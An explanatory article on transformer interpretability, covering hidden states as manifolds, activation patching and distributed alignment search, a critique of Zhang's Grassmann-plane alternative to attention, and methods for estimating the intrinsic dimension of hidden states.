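# Transformer hidden states as a semantic manifold, and what geometry and causal tests show about reasoning

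## Hidden states, manifolds and causal tests

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every stage of the computation, it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A hidden state with 3,584 numbers, for example, is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, so a model's hidden states form a cloud of points with some shape.

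Many researchers describe that shape as a manifold, roughly a curved surface, on which nearby points have related meanings. Some also describe reasoning as movement over this surface. The two ideas need separate evidence. Measurements of hidden states can establish a shape, but it is harder to find out whether the model relies on that shape to produce its answers. This usually requires altering hidden states and observing how the output changes.

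### From a prompt to the next token

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers, using prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen splits numbers into digits, so 60 becomes two tokens, 6 and 0. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 3,584 numbers in a table, so every 6 in the text starts from the same vector. The vectors then go through 28 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

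Attention moves information between positions. The block consists of several heads (28 in Qwen) that work side by side. At position $i$, a head gives a weight to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, then adds up transformed copies of the states at those positions in proportion to the weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head as

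$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the state at position $j$, the $W$ matrices come from training, and $d_h$ is the size of the head (128 in Qwen). The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If a head at the position of 10 gives a high weight to the position of 60, then information about 60 arrives where the model is processing 10.

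The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a wider list (18,944 numbers in Qwen), applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to 3,584 numbers. People usually call the entries of the wider list the transformer's neurons.

Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each one adds to it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{ff}_i^{(\ell)}$$

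Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term depends on the previous layer's states at positions 1 to $i$, and the feed-forward term depends only on the state at position $i$ after the attention output is added. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this design makes the residual stream the only channel through which the parts of the model pass information across layers and positions. That makes it a natural place to observe the model's computation and intervene on it.

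After the last layer $L$, the model takes the state at the final position $n$, rescales it (layer normalization, LN below), and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result $z$ holds one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the form that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give:

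$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_n^{(L)}), \qquad p(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A model that answers the prompt above correctly puts most of the probability on 6. The software appends the 6 and runs the model again to get the 0.

Some newer models instead have several parallel residual streams for each token and mix them with learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to these models.

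### Two kinds of path

The hidden states for one piece of text form a grid, with token positions along one side and layers up the other. In papers, a model's "path" or "trajectory" may mean the sequence of states across layers at a single position, from the token's starting vector to the last layer. It may also mean the sequence of states across tokens at a single layer, as the text gets longer.

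In the update equation, a token's state at each layer is its state at the previous layer plus an update. States at successive tokens are not related this way. For example, the model computes the layer-13 state at token 34 from the layer-12 states at token 34 and the tokens before it, not from the layer-13 state at token 33. A smooth curve across tokens may therefore be a fair description of how the states are arranged, but it does not show that one state on the curve turned into the next. When a model generates text, successive positions are also linked through the output, because the final state at each position determines the probabilities for the next token, which then becomes part of the input.

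*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured the paths of hidden states across tokens and across layers in Qwen3-4B as it processed English stories. At the last word of a sentence, the path across tokens turned least and the path across layers came closer to a straight line. However, the step from one token to the next was largest just after the sentence ended. These are correlations in a single model, but they show that "the trajectory changes at sentence endings" could refer to several different measurements.

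One variant, in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), averages the states of all tokens at each layer and tracks that average from layer to layer. Another, in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), represents the whole text so far as one vector after each written reasoning step, which gives a coarser version of the path across tokens.

### Manifolds, by way of a circle

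Each point of a circle drawn on a tilted sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, so the circle's ambient dimension is 3. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle around the circle, locates any point on it. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) define a manifold roughly as a smooth set in which a fixed number of coordinates can describe the neighbourhood of any point. The circle fits this definition because the part near any point looks like a straight line, which needs only one coordinate.

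A geodesic is a shortest path that stays on the manifold. Between opposite points of the circle, it is half the circumference, about 3.14, while the straight line has length 2 and runs through the centre, where the circle has no points. The difference can be much larger. Removing a small piece of the circle leaves two ends that are close in a straight line but nearly a full circumference apart along the curve. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, give a physical example. An ethanol molecule has nine atoms and so 27 coordinates, but its main movements are the rotations of two groups of atoms. The molecule can't take most of the positions on a straight line between two of its configurations.

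Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way to visualize hidden states. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For a circle in three-dimensional space, it finds two directions in the circle's plane, each with half of the variation, and no variation in the third direction. PCA therefore gives a dimension of 2, although the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1, because PCA fits flat spaces and the smallest flat space that contains a circle is a plane. A spring-shaped coil needs all three principal components, but its intrinsic dimension is also 1. Specialized estimators can recover the intrinsic dimension from a finite sample, but they also make errors.

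Claims about manifolds in language models may concern all of a model's hidden states or only those for one concept. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) hypothesizes that each layer has one smooth manifold containing every hidden state any text could produce, with an intrinsic dimension far below the ambient dimension. A concept manifold is the set of states for the values of one concept, such as the days of the week. Evidence for many concept manifolds would not by itself establish Mabrok's hypothesis, since separate curves need not join into one smooth surface. Lombardo and colleagues also describe a trajectory on a manifold, but each point on theirs is a whole subspace rather than a hidden state. It is the subspace from which a trained decoder can best read off the next token at a given layer.

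Two views of how models encode concepts recur in this literature. One, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model encodes each concept along a straight direction, so moving a hidden state farther along that direction adds more of the concept. In the classic example from word vectors, which Ferrando and colleagues repeat, subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result close to the vector for Paris.

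On the curved view, the hidden states for the values of one concept lie on a curved manifold of low intrinsic dimension. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe a loop for the days of the week, with Sunday next to Monday. The days could not be arranged this way along a single straight direction.

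Hidden states for numbers may lie along a curve and still be in order along one straight direction. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen relies on such a direction when it compares numbers.

### Two meanings of "causal"

The attention formula sums only over positions $j \le i$. Engineers call this restriction the causal mask and a model that has it a causal language model. Because of the mask, the hidden states at 60 are the same whether the prompt continues with "and 10" or "and 99", so Qwen can't begin to compare the two numbers until it gets to the second one.

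The other meaning is the ordinary scientific one, in which A causes B if changing A changes B. The mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier states, but it doesn't show which earlier tokens, or which features of their states, affect the answer. Finding that out requires intervening on those tokens or features and checking whether the answer changes.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

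A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict some property from hidden states. If it does well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable. Probing takes little effort, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between states and labels, and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the state. Comparison scores help researchers check for this. For example, Hindupur and colleagues also trained probes to predict numbers from hidden states at positions that could not depend on those numbers, and used the scores as a baseline.

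Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a base prompt, puts the saved state in the matching place, and lets the rest of the computation continue. In the notation of causal inference, the result is $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h))$, the output on the base prompt $x$ when the researcher sets the state $h$ to $\tilde h$. Some experiments put in zeros, an average state or a noisy state instead, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that zeros and noise can take the model to states it never reaches in normal use, where its behaviour may not be informative.

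Steering also replaces a hidden state, but with one the researcher has calculated. Linear steering moves the state along a straight line between two states, $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering does the same interpolation in the coordinates of a fitted manifold. Between opposite points on the circle, linear steering passes through the empty centre halfway, while manifold steering goes from 0° to 180° through 90° and stays on the circle.

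### One patch, worked through

In this example, the source prompt is a request for the maximum of 60 and 10, and the base prompt is a request for the maximum of 3 and 10. Without patching, the source run gives 60 and the base run gives 10. Copying a hidden state at the first number from the source run into the base run can have four kinds of result.

- The model still outputs 10. Perhaps the copied state carries nothing that matters for the comparison. But later positions may have already taken in what they needed at an earlier layer, or another part of the model may have made up for the change, so this outcome is weak evidence of irrelevance.
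- The model outputs 60. The patch carried over the value itself, and later layers wrote it out.
- The model outputs 3. This is the wrong answer to both prompts, which is what makes it informative. The patch made the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then wrote out whichever number stood first in the base prompt. What moved was the position of the winner and not its value.
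- The model outputs something else. The patch may have carried over a mixture of information, or simply damaged the computation.

Hindupur and colleagues use this pair to explain their method, and report that successful patches give the third result, 3 rather than 60. The experiments themselves used numbers of equal length so that the tokens in the two prompts lined up. In one run, the source pair was 99 and 61, the base pair was 12 and 61, and a patch at the first number changed the answer from 61 to 12.

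Some patches also produced a mixture of numbers from the two prompts. With a source pair of 55 and 70 and a base pair of 55 and 33, copying the full state at the last digit of the second number produced 30. The 3 comes from the base prompt's 33 and the 0 from the source prompt's 70. So the full state at that token seems to encode both the token's own digit and the outcome of the comparison, and patching it transfers both.

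### Scoring a hypothesis, and searching for the right subspace

Single examples can mislead, so researchers state in advance what output a proposed mechanism predicts for each patch. The share of patches for which the model's output matches the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the proposed mechanism is "the state determines which position wins", the predicted output for the worked example is 3, and an output of 60 counts as a failure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means each possible intervention has the same effect in the proposed algorithm as in the network. The score can be misleading when there are few possible answers. On a true-or-false task, a patch that does nothing still scores whenever the predicted answer matches the original one, whereas it would score zero in the number task.

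The mixture of digits above suggests patching less than the full state. If $P$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span some subspace, then

$$h' = h + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

replaces the part of $h$ inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. The difficulty is to find the subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed to search for it by training, a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). The network's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, adjusts only the choice of subspace until patches produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

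Their toy example shows how testing individual neurons can miss a variable that is spread over several of them. A tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are the inputs after a rotation by 20°, and it outputs "true" when the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons are about −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and about 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first neuron stood for the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should flip the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis fails. Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20° makes the first coordinate exactly the first input. If we copy that coordinate instead and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer flips to "true".

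In a transformer, nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so it has to be found by a trained search, which can overfit its examples. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction on 16 examples, accuracy was perfect on those 16 but 0.688 on fresh ones, so they moved to 128. Even a high score on fresh examples doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace with a perfect score for the relation between the two words, such as that a dog is a mammal. Closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

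## The proposal that reasoning is movement on a semantic manifold

Zhang (2025), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, states the broad version of the idea as four theses:

1. A language model's hidden states are points on a high-dimensional semantic manifold, and each run of the model over a text traces a path on it.
2. Attention takes a hidden state and, by comparing it with the states at other positions, lifts it into a much larger space of relations between pairs of tokens.
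3. Later layers constrain this lift. The larger space allows a huge range of configurations, and training restricts the model to those that support useful behaviour.
4. Reasoning is the repeated sampling and refinement of the manifold's geometry, as layer after layer deforms the representation.

The first thesis has little content unless the dimension is specified, because the full space of hidden states is itself a manifold and any set of states lies on it. Zhang gives no intrinsic dimension and no distance measure, whereas Mabrok derives distance from changes in the next-token probabilities. The fourth thesis is even harder to test. Every layered network deforms its representation layer by layer, including one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so the description doesn't distinguish reasoning from other computation. Zhang's path also runs across the layers in a single pass,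 while a written chain of reasoning takes many passes.

### Why Zhang considers attention opaque

For a text of $L$ tokens, each attention head produces an $L \times L$ table of weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, a text of 1,000 tokens gives about 392 million weights across all heads and layers, even after the causal mask removes nearly half of each table. Anyone can inspect a single table, but Zhang argues that the tables together have too many degrees of freedom for a small set of invariants to describe the model's overall behaviour. Invariants are fixed quantities that summarize a system, as total energy does in physics. On this view, large models are opaque because attention is their core operation, and not just because they are large.

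A weakness of this argument is that the weights cannot vary independently, because the model computes them from the hidden states. Once the states entering a layer are fixed, so are all of that layer's tables. The lack of a known set of invariants also doesn't prove that none exists, and mathematicians have made some progress. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) takes an analysis that treats tokens as interacting particles and extends it to causal attention. The particles gather into clusters under certain conditions on the trained matrices. *Mind the Gap* (2025) analyses how attention layers with random weights can make the states of all tokens converge. Both papers study simplified or untrained networks, so Zhang could still be right about trained ones.

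A neat mathematical description of attention can also be false. In *A Reproduction Study*, Sarıtaş and Yıldız tested a claim that attention performs kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA. The theory predicts a trained model's value vectors (the transformed states that attention adds up). The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was at most 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zhang's theses make no predictions specific enough to test this way.

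### Planes in place of attention

Zhang proposes a different architecture, which replaces each attention block with operations on planes. A learned matrix first reduces the 256-number hidden state at each position $t$ to a vector $z_t$ of 32 numbers. The layer then pairs $z_t$ with the reduced states at fixed distances, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 positions away.

Two vectors that point in different directions span a plane through the origin. The set of all such planes in 32-dimensional space is a manifold of dimension 60, called a Grassmann manifold. To give the network a plane as a list of numbers, Zhang uses Plücker coordinates. Vectors $u$ and $v$ have one coordinate for every pair of entries $i < j$:

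$$p_{ij} = u_i v_j - u_j v_i$$

With 32 entries there are 496 coordinates. Three entries are enough to see how they work. For $u = (1, 0, 2)$ and $v = (0, 1, 1)$:

$$p_{12} = 1 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0 = 1, \qquad p_{13} = 1 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 0 = 1, \qquad p_{23} = 0 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 1 = -2$$

The plane has coordinates $(1, 1, -2)$. Replacing $v$ by $u + v = (1, 1, 3)$ gives $1 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 1 = 1$, $1 \cdot 3 - 2 \cdot 1 = 1$, and $0 \cdot 3 - 2 \cdot 1 = -2$. The coordinates are the same, as expected, since $u$ and $u + v$ span the same plane as $u$ and $v$. Doubling $v$ doubles all the coordinates, and Zhang removes this difference by scaling the list to length 1. Swapping $u$ and $v$ reverses every sign, so the order of the two tokens still matters.

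A second learned matrix turns the 496 coordinates back into 256 numbers, and the layer averages the results over all the distances to get a vector $g_t$. It then mixes $g_t$ with the old state $h_t$:

$$\tilde h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_t + (1 - \alpha_t) \odot g_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The layer computes the gate $\alpha_t$, a list of 256 numbers between 0 and 1, from $h_t$ and $g_t$. Where an entry of the gate is 0.9, the new state keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% from the plane features. An ordinary feed-forward block follows.

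Zhang's layer always uses positions at the same distances, whereas an attention head selects positions by content. With six layers and a maximum distance of 16, information can travel at most 96 positions. The 12-layer version has the schedule 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 12, 16, 16. If that means one distance per layer, the reach is 86 positions in a text of 256 tokens. Fixed distances make computation grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, although Zhang's implementation ran slower than the transformer at lengths up to 256 tokens.

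Zhang hopes the plane features will be easier to summarize than attention tables, but leaves summarizing them to future work. At the sizes used in the experiments, the planes have more degrees of freedom than there are attention weights. On 128 tokens, the four attention heads in a layer of the comparison transformer produce about 33,000 weights, while the six distances produce 725 planes with 60 degrees of freedom each, or 43,500 in total. The attention weights outnumber these degrees of freedom only on longer texts.

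### Results on language modelling and sentence pairs

Zhang trained both kinds of model on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and measured their perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 250 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 250.

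| Layers | Text length | Transformer (parameters) | Grassmann model (parameters) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 248.4 (12.6M) | 275.7 (13.0M) | 11.0% |
| 6 | 128 | 253.6 (12.6M) | 282.3 (13.0M) | 11.3% |
| 12 | 256 | 235.2 (17.3M) | 261.1 (18.2M) | 11.0% |

Zhang summarizes the gap as 10 to 15%. The paper's prose compares the six-layer scores with different baselines from those in its table: 282.3 with 248.4, and 275.7 with a range of 241.0 to 253.6. These baselines would put the gaps between 9% and 14%. Zhang also suggests that the gap narrows in deeper models, but the tabulated scores don't show this.

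A bigger concern is that Zhang's baseline transformers may have been weak. alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, reran the experiments and published the trained models as *Attention Is Not All You Need* (alphaXiv, 2026). Its best Grassmann model reached 244.61, slightly better than any of Zhang's, but its best transformer reached 168.68, which makes the gap 45%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the Grassmann model used a text length of 128 and the transformer used 256. Still, it suggests that Zhang's transformers performed far below what a transformer of this size can achieve, and that the 10 to 15% figure understates the gap.

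The second test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. Both competitors were small classifiers on top of DistilBERT, an existing language model. The Grassmann classifier labelled 85.38% of the test pairs correctly and the transformer classifier 85.11%. The test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the difference is about 27 pairs, which a change of random seed could plausibly produce or erase. When alphaXiv trained classifiers from scratch, the Grassmann version led by more, 71.25% to 66.71%. That is the best evidence for the architecture, though both scores are far below the 85% reached with DistilBERT.

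### A possible leak of the next token

Zhang writes that the model is causal because each position pairs only with positions to its right, and the formulas also pair $z_t$ with $z_{t+\Delta}$ throughout. This is backwards for a model that predicts the next token. The state at position $t$ has to predict token $t+1$, but pairing at $\Delta = 1$ would mix in the state of that token.

The model could easily exploit such a leak. Suppose the reduction step sets the first entry of every $z$ to 1, which its formula allows. Then $p_{1j} = z_{t+1,j} - z_{t,j}$, so the plane features contain the difference between the next token's state and the current one, up to a scale factor. A model with access to this difference should reach a very low perplexity. The scores, between 261 and 282, are far too high for that, which suggests that the description is misworded and the program actually pairs each position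 with earlier ones.

This is an inference, since Zhang links no code. alphaXiv's score of 244.61 also looks like a score from a model without a leak, but its description of the models doesn't specify the direction either. Anyone could check those models by changing one token in a text and seeing whether the predictions at earlier positions change, though this wouldn't show what Zhang's program did.

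### What the experiments test

Assuming there was no leak, the experiments show that a small network can learn something about language by mixing nearby states through plane features. State-space models, which Zhang also discusses, had already shown that text can be processed without attention. The results don't show that the geometry helps. To show that, Zhang would need a control model with the same distances and gates but a simpler way of combining two states, such as concatenating them.

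The results have even less bearing on the four theses. Zhang didn't measure the shape of any transformer's hidden states, or alter those states to see what would change. The Grassmann manifold in the new architecture is there by design. Any two vectors that don't lie on the same line span a plane, so the plane features would lie on the manifold even if the input were gibberish. Each layer also computes these features afresh from the hidden states and passes only an ordinary vector of 256 numbers to the next layer.

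Zhang concludes that with a rich enough geometric rule, "semantic reasoning can emerge even without explicit attention weights". The only reasoning task was SNLI, which requires a single three-way choice per example, and DistilBERT, a transformer with attention, had already processed the sentences. Neither experiment involved multi-step reasoning.

### Two other broad frameworks

*Deep Manifold Part 2* (Ma and Shi, 2025) takes its geometry from the Numerical Manifold Method, a civil engineering method that Shi created. The method models complicated materials, such as fractured rock, with overlapping smooth patches. Ma and Shi define the geometry of layer $k$ in the same way, as a union of smooth pieces, $\mathcal{M}_k = \bigcup_i \mathcal{M}_{k,i}$. They set no limit on the number of pieces and count a single point as a manifold, so any set of hidden states fits the definition.

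Ma and Shi call causality "an ordered manifold geometry". The order is partial, with causes before their effects, and it determines which states count as neighbours. In their account, an intervention is a change in the conditions that direct the network's path, such as the prompt. They treat relations that survive noise and distortion as causal, and those that collapse as mere correlations. But correlations can also be very stable. A falling barometer predicts storms despite noise and in any units, yet pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Ma and Shi also focus mainly on how networks learn about cause and effect in the world, which is a separate question from whether a particular hidden state causes a model's answer.

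They partly agree with Zhang about reasoning. They describe a chain of thought as a constraint that selects a path through the stacked pieces, but call the appearance of built-in reasoning a mirage, because the network has only learned to approximate patterns in its data. They predict, for instance, that errors will eventually grow as models get more parameters, but don't say at what size. They support their account mostly by analogy with numerical engineering rather than with measurements on trained networks.

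Liang's *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (July 2026) is closer to testable science. It uses a fibre bundle, which is a base space with a copy of another space attached at every point. The base is the line of token positions, and the space attached at each position is the full, flat space of hidden states. Despite the paper's title, this definition does not use the curved surface of meanings from Zhang's first thesis. Liang, who writes that "the geometry is the map, not the territory", treats the layers as steps in time and the transformer as a step-by-step approximation to a continuous flow.

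Much of the framework restates what transformers already do in other terms. For example, Liang derives the softmax in attention as the best trade-off between giving weight to high scores and spreading weight evenly. The derivation is correct, but it holds for any scores, including those of an untrained network. The models' normalization step contains a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero, and calculus shows that the step can magnify a small change by at most $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. Liang reports a perfect fit to this inverse-square-root scaling in $\varepsilon$ ($R^2 = 1.000$) as confirmation, but one would expect that fit because the network computes the normalization formula directly.

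Other predictions could have failed, including an abrupt change in behaviour at a limit on context length and a training process that keeps circulating instead of settling into equilibrium. Liang ran six groups of experiments across five model families, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and reports agreement with the theory. The circulation appeared under two training algorithms, so it is less likely to be a side effect of one of them. However, these predictions are about stability, context and training, and none distinguishes a model that reasons well from one that reasons badly.

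Liang also found that forcing a trained, frozen network to violate the framework's structure made it unstable, but networks trained under the same constraint from the start were stable. Networks that develop this structure may therefore come to depend on it, but it may not be necessary for every transformer.

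## Testing whether hidden states form a manifold

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough. So any 10,000 hidden states lie on a one-dimensional manifold, and so do any 10,000 random vectors.

Even collecting every hidden state a model can produce would give only a finite set, because the model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that the exact intrinsic dimension of a language model's hidden states is therefore zero under the standard mathematical definitions, since isolated points have dimension zero. A useful manifold claim has to be approximate, for example, that the states lie close to a surface of a certain dimension whose size and curvature are limited.

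### Putting limits on the surface

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) makes this precise with four limits: the dimension $d$, the volume $V$ (length for a curve, area for a surface), the reach $\tau$ and the permitted error $\varepsilon$. The limit on volume excludes a curve through 10,000 scattered points, because it would be extremely long. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 0.5 has a reach of 0.5, because its centre is equally far from every point of the circle. The reach limits both curvature and how close two stretches of the manifold can come to each other. If two strands run 0.02 apart, the reach is at most 0.01.

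The data must fit inside a ball of radius 1, and the error is the average squared distance from a data point to the manifold. Given enough random samples, the algorithm reports one of two statements, and with high probability the statement is true:

- Some manifold of dimension $d$ has volume at most $CV$, reach at least $\tau/C$ and error at most $C\varepsilon$.
- No manifold of dimension $d$ has volume at most $V/C$, reach at least $C\tau$ and error at most $\varepsilon/C$.

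The constant $C$ depends only on $d$. Both statements can be true at once, for instance when the best manifold needs slightly more volume than $V$, and then either answer is correct. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the algorithm needs a number of samples of the order of

$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right)$$

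The formula doesn't include the ambient dimension, so hidden states with 4,096 entries need no more samples than states with 100. But the intrinsic dimension $n$ is in the exponent. With $V = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $N_p$ is about 42 for a curve and about $10^{15}$ for a ten-dimensional manifold. Smaller samples might be enough in practice, since the formula only gives a sample size that is guaranteed to be sufficient, but the guaranteed running time also grows exponentially with $n$. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the test can't be used on real data because the theory doesn't give values for key constants.

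When samples are noisy, the accuracy of a fitted manifold also depends on the ambient dimension. Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data*, give an algorithm that constructs a manifold from noisy samples if the noise is small enough. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) works out the requirements of a related fitting theorem. The theorem's guaranteed error is at least proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in each coordinate and $D$ is the ambient dimension. For $D = 4{,}096$, $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ is $64\sigma$. The number of samples also limits accuracy, and for a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the error from sampling takes roughly a thousand times as many samples.

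### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most studies of neural networks therefore estimate only the dimension and do not test volume, reach or error. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common method. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

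Suppose the points are a random scatter on a $d$-dimensional manifold, with a density that is roughly constant out to $r_2$. Exactly one other point lies closer than $r_2$, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power $d$. So the chance that this point lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre is $(1/x)^d$. Writing $\mu$ for the ratio $r_2/r_1$, this gives

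$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1} \quad (\mu \ge 1)$$

The density of the points has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. If the ratios for $N$ points are independent, their log-likelihood is $N \ln d - (d+1)\sum \ln \mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $N/d = \sum \ln \mu_i$, so the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

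For example, take five points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.05, 1.3 and 1.15. Their logarithms are about 0.095, 0.182, 0.049, 0.262 and 0.140, which add up to 0.729, so the estimate is $5/0.729$, or about 6.9. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing $N$ with $N-1$ removes a bias, which lowers the estimate to 5.5. With five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 14.1. Real studies use thousands of points, so their intervals are much narrower, but they don't account for violations of the assumptions.

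### Noise, sample size and scale

Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension of 50,000 points on a flat plane with a little noise in 20 other directions. When they used about 1,000 of the points, they got the correct estimate of 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

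In a more extreme case, Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added noise. The two-neighbour estimate was 2.99, although the spiral's true dimension is 1. Their alternative, Gride, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, to reduce the effect of small-scale noise.

In high dimensions, the estimates tend to be too low. The ratios get closer to 1 as $d$ grows (at $d = 100$, half of them are below 1.007), and the number of points needed to keep the density constant out to the second neighbour grows exponentially with $d$. Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimate gets much worse as the true dimension rises.

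For language models, the choice of words can affect the estimated dimension as much as any of the factors above. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at a chosen word and took the hidden state there. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 different prepositions. When the sample had 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate. The first result may therefore reflect the number of different words sampled rather than richer meanings in nouns.

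This happens because states for the same word cluster together. Suppose Gride uses the 128 nearest neighbours of each state. With 400 states per word, all of these neighbours can belong to the same word, so the estimate describes how one word varies with context. But if there are only four states per word, nearly all the neighbours belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. For $N$ states and $k$ neighbours, the switch begins at $N/k$ different words, or 78 in this case. The switch occurred where predicted in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested.

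### Dimension from layer to layer

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied the two-neighbour method to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the early layers and then fell to between 5 and 7. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell less, to about 22 in the two largest. The states just after the peak were best for recognizing an image's class or a protein's family.

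Language models have a similar peak in estimated dimension. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that it appears in the intermediate layers, is much lower for random text, and is absent in untrained models. The peak also roughly separates layers whose states do poorly on tests of syntax and meaning from layers whose states do fairly well. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's estimated dimension and how well its states predict brain activity. Both results suggest that the peak is related to language processing, but neither study changed the dimension to test its effect on the output.

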